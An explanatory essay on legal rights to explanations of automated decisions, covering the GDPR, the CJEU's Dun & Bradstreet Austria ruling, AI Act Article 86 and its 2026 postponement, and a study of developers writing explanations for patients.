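The company might owe April an explanation even if explanations never improved anyone's decisions. One argument is that respect requires the company to tell her why it turned her down for something that matters to her. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". The other argument is that April needs an explanation to defend herself, since she can't dispute grounds she doesn't know.

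Experiments can't refute the first argument, but they are relevant to the second, because an explanation hasn't given April what she needed if she can't use it to find or contest a mistake.

In many countries, when a person rejects a job applicant, the employer doesn't have to give reasons. So anyone who thinks the company owes April more must explain why automated decisions are different. EU judges answer that automated processing of personal data carries particular risks. EU law is a useful example because it entitles different people to different information.

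### A phone contract for ten euros a month

If the company is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them significantly. The preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even when a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

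Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and said the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, yet the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

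CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert listed what the agency should give her, including the data it had used about her, the formula, and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the agency's explanation. The judges had noticed that although the information CK received put her credit standing as very good, the actual assessment had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

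### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people like CK have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. The law therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and comprehensible. Dun & Bradstreet's account apparently wasn't faithful, because it didn't match the assessment that lost CK her contract.

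A company that handed over its formula would fail the second. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, because the right exists mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. A list of the ranking model's weights would give April nothing to dispute. The Court added that a company can't escape the duty by pointing out how complex its system is.

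Under the judgment, April must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". April needs the second part, because hearing that the system marked her down for a gap in employment is much more useful than hearing that it read her employment dates. The duty to explain the principles applied seems to cover this anyway.

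The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which, as Sullivan warned, can be true and still hide the main reason for a decision. A court that took the words "actually applied" seriously would probably reject an explanation that hid the main reason.

The judges did not give CK everything the expert had listed. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. April can't run faithfulness tests, but review by an authority partly solves this problem, because the authority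 can demand the information it needs to run them.

But April may not be able to use this right, because a manager makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. So April would have to argue that the manager does little more than follow the ranking.

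### Recipients in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. If April's company built its own ranking system, the company is both.

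| Recipient | Provision | What the recipient should get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person subject to a fully automated decision | GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences | May 2018 |
| Deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | A system whose output it can interpret, with instructions covering accuracy and known limits | 2 December 2027 |
| Employee who oversees the system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The ability to override or stop the system, with suitable training and authority | 2 December 2027 |
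| Person affected by a decision based on the system's output | AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

The Act gives operators information so they can use a system properly and catch its mistakes. Under Article 14, the hiring manager should be able to stay aware of her own tendency to rely too much on the system. That is a lot to expect, since people in experiments accepted many wrong answers even when they had explanations.

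April has a right to an explanation under Article 86 if the decision affects her significantly and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must tell her what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. She can also use this right when a person made the final decision, so it could help her where the GDPR doesn't.

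### What applies in December 2026

All the AI Act's provisions in the table were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review reports that the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment is 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

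The postponement covers the duties to deployers and overseers. Article 86 is in another chapter and the amendment doesn't change it, so it seems to have applied since August. If so, companies owe people like April explanations sixteen months before providers have to supply the instructions that would help companies write them.

But April might still get no explanation. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the articles that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that doesn't want to explain its ranking could raise both points, and courts will have to decide whether they are valid. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

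### When developers write for patients

These laws require companies to explain but don't specify which employee writes the explanation, and it will often be a developer. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers write these explanations and whether a written policy helps.

The study's 194 participants were graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had already worked or interned in the field. For a homework task of about eight hours, they received a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The model grades the disease from 0 to 4 using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The students had to explain the system in general, as in a handbook for nurses, and a single result, as in a handout for a patient.

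The first experiment, with 124 students, compared six versions of a policy. Some students got a one-sentence request for plain language and clear explanations, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave the purpose as preserving people's dignity, some gave it as helping humans and AI work together, and the rest gave no purpose. These differences had little effect. Few students named the organisation responsible for the system, although they were asked to in the first sentence of every version.

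In the second experiment, 70 students got the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. They complied with more of the requirements, but only 20% reported which personal data the system had used, though the Court of Justice expects at least that. Only 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm.

Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations across both experiments would make little sense to someone without machine-learning expertise. Almost all the handouts in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye picture, often with no explanation of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Most students (66%) didn't connect their explanation to how people would use the device. About a fifth of the explanations for patients contained unexplained medical terms, and only four met the eighth-grade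 reading level that the policy required.

Grading made a clear difference only to the problem of context, and stricter enforcement may not explain all of that improvement. The second group of students took the course in a different semester and knew they were writing for nurses and patients, whereas the first group had to choose an audience.

The researchers judged the explanations themselves and didn't show them to patients. The students couldn't consult a nurse, and their lectures on explanation had mostly covered technical methods. A company's developers might do better with help from colleagues who know the users. But some students did well with the same preparation. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to their sight, and urged them to see a specialist.

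The experiment supports Miller's warning about programmers who design for themselves, and Nahar and colleagues cite the same book by Cooper. It isn't evidence against giving developers their own explanations. The students could produce what a developer might want to see, but they mistakenly gave it to patients. One student objected to the task, writing that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". This is true of many software teams, which is a good reason not to let them write April's letter alone.

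### What legal reasons do

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes that giving reasons serves in law. They argue that explanations of models for end users fail to serve, or are unsuited to, three of them, and they think better writing wouldn't solve the problem.

The first purpose is to improve the decision. A judge who has to write down her reasons will think more slowly and may find that she can't defend the result she had in mind. Having to give reasons doesn't affect a model this way. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that it might influence the people who design and use the model, but expect the effect to be small. They may be underestimating it. If the company had to tell 600 applicants that it had marked them down for gaps between jobs, somebody there would probably ask whether it should be using gaps to judge applicants.

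The second purpose is to help people challenge decisions. According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, methods like SHAP give experts clues that need further investigation, and most other people can't interpret the results. The company also has little reason to help the applicant, since the two may want opposite outcomes.

Giving people reasons also acknowledges them as agents who can think for themselves. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone in this way, though they leave the question open. But April wants respect from the company, which is made up of people who chose to use the system.

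The last purpose of an explanation is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanations do this too well. People accept decisions more readily when they hear reasons, even empty ones, and language models can write convincing reasons for wrong answers. A right to explanation might then mostly help companies persuade people not to complain. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that in some cases the right could do end users more harm than good, but they admit that they have no alternative.

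Language models have improved since 2023 and can turn a chart into a letter that most people could read. This ability weakens the second objection and increases the danger of persuasion.

CK's case supports both sides. The agency gave her an account that was of little use and apparently wrong, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues would predict. But because the account existed, a court could compare it with the refusal and see that the two didn't match. Even so, more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg, which sent the case back to Vienna.

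### Reasons, records and an appeal

One can answer Wasserman Rozen and colleagues by separating a right to reasons from a right to see into the model. Institutions gave people reasons long before machine learning. The company could send April a letter stating which data it used, which criteria it applied and what counted most against her. It could keep a record of her application as the system read it, the version of the model, her rank and who made the final decision. And it could let her appeal to someone who could reverse the rejection and would have to give reasons for upholding it. That would bring back a human decision-maker who has to think about whether they can defend the result.

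The Court of Justice of the European Union cites official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to tell people the criteria behind a decision, but needn't disclose the full algorithm. Nahar and colleagues found a similar preference when they spoke to patients and medical staff. End users tended not to want technical explanations and cared more about whether a model was involved, what data it used and whether outsiders had audited it.

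This answer works only if the reasons in the letter are the real ones. If the letter gives April's test score as the reason when the gap decided her rank, the company breaks the rule about principles "actually applied", however clearly it writes the letter. An appeal won't necessarily reveal the error, because a reviewer who sees only the rank and the letter may just agree, or invent a new justification unrelated to the original decision. Before the company writes to April, a developer has to rerun her application without the gap to see whether her rank changes.
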